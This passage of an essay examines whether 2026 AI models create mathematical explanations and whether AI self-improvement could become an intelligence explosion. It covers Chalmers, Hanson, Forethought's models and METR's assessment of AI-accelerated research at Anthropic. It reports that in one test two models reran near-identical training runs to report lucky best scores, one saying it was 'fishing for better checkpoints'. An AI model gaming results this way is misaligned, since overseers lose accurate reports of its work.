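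OpenAI's model proved that it can. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the textbook simplex method could be fast in every case only if the conjecture were true, so the proof rules that out. She expects little practical effect, because the smallest solid the construction yields has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, by an AI's estimate, and working programs use tricks that the textbook version leaves out. The second result, which researchers had wanted for decades, is a linear programming method whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its numbers have.

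The Hirsch result is a good example of an explanation because it answers a yes-or-no question and also shows why nobody had managed to prove the textbook method fast. The geometry result from May is another, since the model brought ideas from algebraic number theory to a question about distances between points. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that such models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. It would be strange to say that a person who had done these things had explained nothing.

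### Solving problems that other people chose

People had chosen all of these problems. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls starting an open online collaboration on the Hirsch question in 2010, and another in 2015 on a problem that OpenAI's model solved on the same day as the Hirsch question. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that the company has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how far researchers steered it. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said, after an earlier batch of results, that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new questions.

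On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch called mental arithmetic mindless because it is a game with a well-defined objective, and contrasted it with gardening. A gardener has no fixed idea of what a garden is and keeps guessing at what this one should be while working on it. A defender of Deutsch can argue that proving a given statement in Lean may be closer to a very hard sum than to gardening, because its objective is perfectly defined. The investor Naval Ravikant, who has interviewed Deutsch, drew a similar line for software in *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (February 2026). He says that programmers still have to step in when they are "actually creating new things or solving new problems", at least until models can reason at higher levels of abstraction.

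But finding a proof is different from doing arithmetic. Someone adding 357 to 753 knows a procedure that is certain to work. No practical procedure of that kind existed for the Riemann hypothesis, which is why it stayed open for 167 years. Whoever looks for a proof has to guess which intermediate claims might be true and useful, test them and drop most of them. So the machine chose many of its own problems, though a person chose the original one. Doctoral students often work on a question their supervisor gave them, and we still count their answers as explanations. It seems, then, that a mind can create explanations without choosing the problem it starts with.

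Supporters of the threshold view therefore face an awkward choice if they accept that the models of 2026 create explanations in mathematics. Deutsch's theory then implies that these models can explain anything, given enough time and memory. But Understanding AI points out that their ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and we could end up with machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Such a machine would be a partial explainer, which Deutsch thinks is impossible. His supporters could blame poor memory or a lack of experience with weddings, and they might be right. They would then have to accept that a sapient machine already exists and that hardly anyone noticed when it arrived.

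Suppose instead that they say a machine is not sapient until it chooses its own problems. A developer can tell a model to pick any open question and work on it. If that were enough, a one-line instruction would bring about the only change of kind in the history of machines, and the machine would understand nothing new. Willingness to choose is therefore a poor candidate for the threshold. The battery of Hendrycks and colleagues does not settle the question either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it leaves out autonomous agency but does not state whether performing on request is enough.

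Choosing well is a much better candidate. A model could list millions of unproved statements in an afternoon, but nearly all of them would be worthless. To find the few that would open up a new field, it would have to judge what is worth knowing, which no proof checker can do for it. If Brown's description still holds, good mathematicians have this ability and the models lack it. Faster proofs alone might never supply it, because the difficulty is in recognizing a good question rather than answering it. Observers could tell fairly easily whether a machine had gained this ability, though it might take some years. If it had, mathematicians would take up a question or definition that the machine had proposed unprompted, and would keep using it because it helped them understand other things.

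## Self-improvement: whether later gains speed up or slow down

A machine that never asked a good question of its own could still change the world very quickly if it were good at improving AI, because each improvement would make it better at that task. The later gains might all be differences of degree, yet come so fast that the first sapient machine would seem minor by comparison. Whether that would happen depends on how much each gain helps with the next.

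### Critical mass

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a small pile, the disturbance soon dies away because too many of the resulting neutrons escape before splitting another atom. In a large enough pile, each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, so that an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were above it and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely below it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it.

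Suppose each idea prompts k further ideas on average. If k is less than 1, the total that one idea leads to, counting itself, is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That gives 10 ideas at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 or above, the total has no limit. The difference is hard to see at first. After five rounds, a mind with k = 0.9 has had about five ideas and one with k = 1.1 about eight. After fifty rounds, the totals are about 10 and 1,280.

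This threshold is similar to the one for inventions in Henrich's tribes, and crossing it need not be a change of kind. A mind with k = 0.9 can still reach an idea a hundred steps from where it started if somebody keeps supplying it with new ideas. On average, it would need about 38,000 of them to get there once. A mind with k = 1.1 would get about 14,000 ideas a hundred steps away from a single starting point. The weaker mind can do what the stronger one does, but too slowly to be practical.

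The comparison assumes that k stays the same however many ideas the mind has already had. But engineers design most real reactors so that k falls as the fuel heats up, which helps keep the reaction steady. Much of the later argument about self-improvement is about whether k also falls in research as ideas accumulate.

### From AI to AI++

Good expected an intelligence explosion because each machine could design a better one. That ability alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and that successor designs one 5 per cent better. If the gains keep halving, every machine improves on the last, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

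The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing condition explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
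4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He made an exception for what he called "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

The first premise is much easier to accept now than in 2010. The second depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if improving it a little produces more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level minds, but parents can't produce more intelligent ones by improving the method. Copying a brain into a computer might have the same problem, since a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Developers' current methods are extendible, because they have produced better models year after year.

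The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and this continues, the fiftieth machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as the designers. Chalmers thought the thesis might well be too modest. He pointed out that Turing's design ability seems only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

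Turing is a weaker example than he looks. Alonzo Church and Emil Post reached much the same results as he did in 1936, and Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in Berlin by 1941. When several people make a discovery at about the same time, existing knowledge probably mattered a good deal as well as their talent, and Turing would not have got as far if he had been born a century earlier.

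Another difficulty is that "ten per cent more intelligent" means little without a scale, and a thesis about proportions can be true on one scale and false on another. Chalmers answered that the argument doesn't need a scale for intelligence as a whole. It needs only some capacity that helps to produce more of itself and that correlates with the abilities people care about. This is a good answer, but it makes the correlation a further premise, which could be false because a machine might become much better at designing machines without becoming much better at anything else.

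The argument also can't settle the dispute about differences in kind, even though its third premise refers to the gap between a mouse and a person. It reaches AI++ by adding many steps of the same size. If the gap between a mouse and a person includes a change of kind, no number of such steps is guaranteed to include another.

Later writers have tended to claim less. Muehlhauser (2012) saw "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion, without assuming that chips would keep improving or that faster computers would mean faster thought. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, separate the feedback loops by what the AI improves: its own software, the design of computer chips, or the factories that make them. Software is the classic case and potentially the fastest, since it doesn't require building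 anything physical.

### Easy improvements first

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Hanson described the picture he thought many people had in mind. An engineer has the job of making itself 1 per cent smarter. When it succeeds, it does the same job again slightly faster. If the first round takes a week and the job never gets harder, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 weeks.

Hanson objected that people usually make the easiest improvements first. The result depends heavily on how quickly the improvements get harder. If each round is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, and every round takes a week. The engineer then gets about 68 per cent smarter each year, which is impressive but not an explosion. If each round is 2 per cent harder, the five-hundredth round takes more than two and a half years.

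He gave several examples of diminishing returns. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so each extra year of education adds less to what people can produce. Average IQ scores rose a great deal in the twentieth century, but at a steady rate, although a population that was getting better at thinking might have been expected to speed up the gains by finding better ways to teach. His best example was chip design. Engineers had designed computers with the help of ever better computers for decades, but the pace of improvement stayed about the same because the designs also became harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that keeping chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

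In all these cases, though, an important part of the process stayed the same. The students kept their human brains, and the chip designers' computers did calculations but seldom chose what to try. A machine that did the whole job would have no such fixed part. In the email debate between Finney and colleagues, John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of finding them rose astronomically. Hanson asked why it should rise that much. He accepted that, other things being equal, a machine able to pass on everything it learnt would improve faster than people do, but said the dispute was about how much faster. Finney suggested adding up all the world's thinking power, human and electronic, and noted that computers would dominate the total within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then the total might double only about every two years, and he doubted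 that this was fast enough for Vinge.

More's simpler objection was that the world already had billions of human-level intelligences, some of them cognitive scientists, and they had not raised their own level. He saw no reason why human-level machines should do better. One machine might think much faster than one person, but people can divide research among a large community. He did think a superintelligence would find the next step easier than people had found theirs. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with steps that took years, decades or even centuries.

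One weakness of the comparison is that AI models are easier to modify than brains. AI researchers test changes to models every day and go back to the old version if a change fails, which a neuroscientist can't do with her own brain. People's failure to improve their own brains may therefore show only that brains are very hard to edit. People have also improved the minds they build, and by 2026 those machines could prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. More was right that faster thinking would not be enough without better ideas about intelligence, but he underestimated how far developers could get with fairly simple ideas and a great deal of computing power.

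### A model with one crucial number

Eth and Davidson (2025) make Hanson's question precise in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought. They ask what would happen if the supply of computer chips stopped growing once AI systems could do all the research and development (R&D) that goes into AI software.

Whether later gains speed up or slow down depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency means how much useful work the software gets out of a given computer. Doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

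To double efficiency once, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, which is Hanson's point that the work gets harder. But each doubling also lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so they get through the work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is:

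2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 2 this is 0.71, so each doubling is faster than the last. At r = 0.5 it is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
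| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

The threshold r = 1 corresponds to k = 1 in Turing's comparison. The reaction stops in a pile that is too small, but software in this model keeps improving forever even at r = 0.5, though at a slowing percentage rate. Above the threshold, the formula gives infinite efficiency in a finite time, 3.4 years at r = 2. That can't happen because every task needs some minimum amount of computing, so r must eventually fall.

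The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives very wide ranges for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, with much of the probability above 1. The essay also warns that the measures of research effort and its results are poor. One likely source of error is that AI experiments grew larger as the number of researchers grew. If bigger experiments produced much of the past progress, an estimate that credits it all to the researchers will be too high for a world in which the number of researchers grows but computing power stays fixed. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments and months-long training runs could slow the loop, but reply that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past.

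*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up from Forethought, estimates the odds. It lets r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress speeds up after AI takes over the research. It also allows for an immediate jump in pace at that point, and for a limit on how efficient software can get. On these assumptions, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten or more would. The follow-up warns against trusting the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress could easily be more than three times as fast for a year, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. A year like that would be extremely disruptive, though far longer than Vinge's day or two.

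### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently there was almost no direct evidence for this argument, because AI did little of the research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provided some in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's staff examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

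The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and the models' fully independent contributions played a small part.

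The finding has weaknesses. Infobae notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His reason is sensible, but the removal means that outsiders have to take METR's word for a good deal.

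Progress can also speed up because of a single new technique, without a self-improvement loop. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models such as o1, which use long chains of reasoning. This technique probably doesn't explain much of METR's result, since the first reasoning models came out in 2024 and were already part of the slower period that METR used for comparison.

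METR's result is more consistent with strong diminishing returns than it might seem. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computers takes four times as much work from the researchers, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's very rough estimate is a tenfold speedup in the researchers' work. Employees' own estimates in informal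 polls ran as high as twelvefold, though METR gave these little weight.

If Cotra is about right, a tenfold gain in research labor doubled the pace of progress. Hanson was therefore right that the work gets harder, and Good was right that better machines can speed up the making of still better ones. But we can't infer from either point whether the pace will keep rising. So far we have only two rates to compare, one before October 2025 and one after. A single jump fits both a one-time gain in researchers' productivity from AI and the start of an explosion. The new pace should be hard to sustain if r is well below 1 and the supply of chips grows no faster, but if r is above 1, the twofold gain should become threefold.

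The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems would build their successors without human help, less than a year away. Cotra says that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

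### Whether the loop needs sapience

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at everything, which is far more than an intelligence explosion requires. A program that could only make AI training more efficient would keep the loop going as long as r stayed above 1, even if it didn't understand the world. In simple versions that already exist, a program alters a training method, runs a test, keeps the change if the score goes up, and tries again. Evolution, which involves no understanding, works in roughly this way and got from bacteria to people.

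Evolution also took more than three billion years. Deutsch's theory suggests that a blind search of this kind would eventually stall, because further progress would need a new explanation of why some methods work. If he is right, an intelligence explosion can't get far unless a sapient mind is involved.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers used a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. People had published that method too recently for either model to have read about it.

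Neither model found anything comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its version made training much slower. The researchers put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for this, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also reran almost identical training runs and reported the best scores. If identical runs typically differ by about a point, the best of twenty will be nearly two points above the average by luck alone. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so they were evidently meant to exploit this variation.

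Mistaking luck for improvement is worse than lacking ideas, because a self-improvement loop that did this would fill up with changes that do nothing. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in its training data, did better by partly rebuilding it, but still did not match it. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them. However, this was only one task, and Owen and Bye point out that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have.

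The two findings of that autumn are compatible. At Anthropic, people chose many of the problems and judged the results, and the models multiplied their output. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The loop that METR measured therefore already includes sapient minds, the researchers, and its speed is no evidence that a loop could run without them.

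It does show that events may not follow the order Good and Chalmers imagined, in which a machine first equals or surpasses people and progress then accelerates. The acceleration at Anthropic began while people still disagreed about whether any machine understood anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already passed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of speed-up. If the pace of progress can double before the first sapient machine exists, that machine may arrive in the middle of the most rapid change rather than at its beginning.

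A sapient machine might also fail to start an intelligence explosion. If the first one cost a million dollars an hour to run, its owners would get more research done by hiring people. Even a cheap one would bring only a one-time gain if r were well below 1 and computing power stopped growing.

Developers find it easiest to automate research whose results a computer can score, so a self-improvement loop may mostly improve abilities that a computer can score. Chalmers's correlation could then fail. Models might get much better every few months at writing code, proving theorems and training other models, while their judgment about which questions are worth asking hardly improved. But AI research also depends on that judgment, because each experiment takes computing time from others. Without people in the loop, the models would have to make those judgments themselves, or a great many experiments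 would be wasted.
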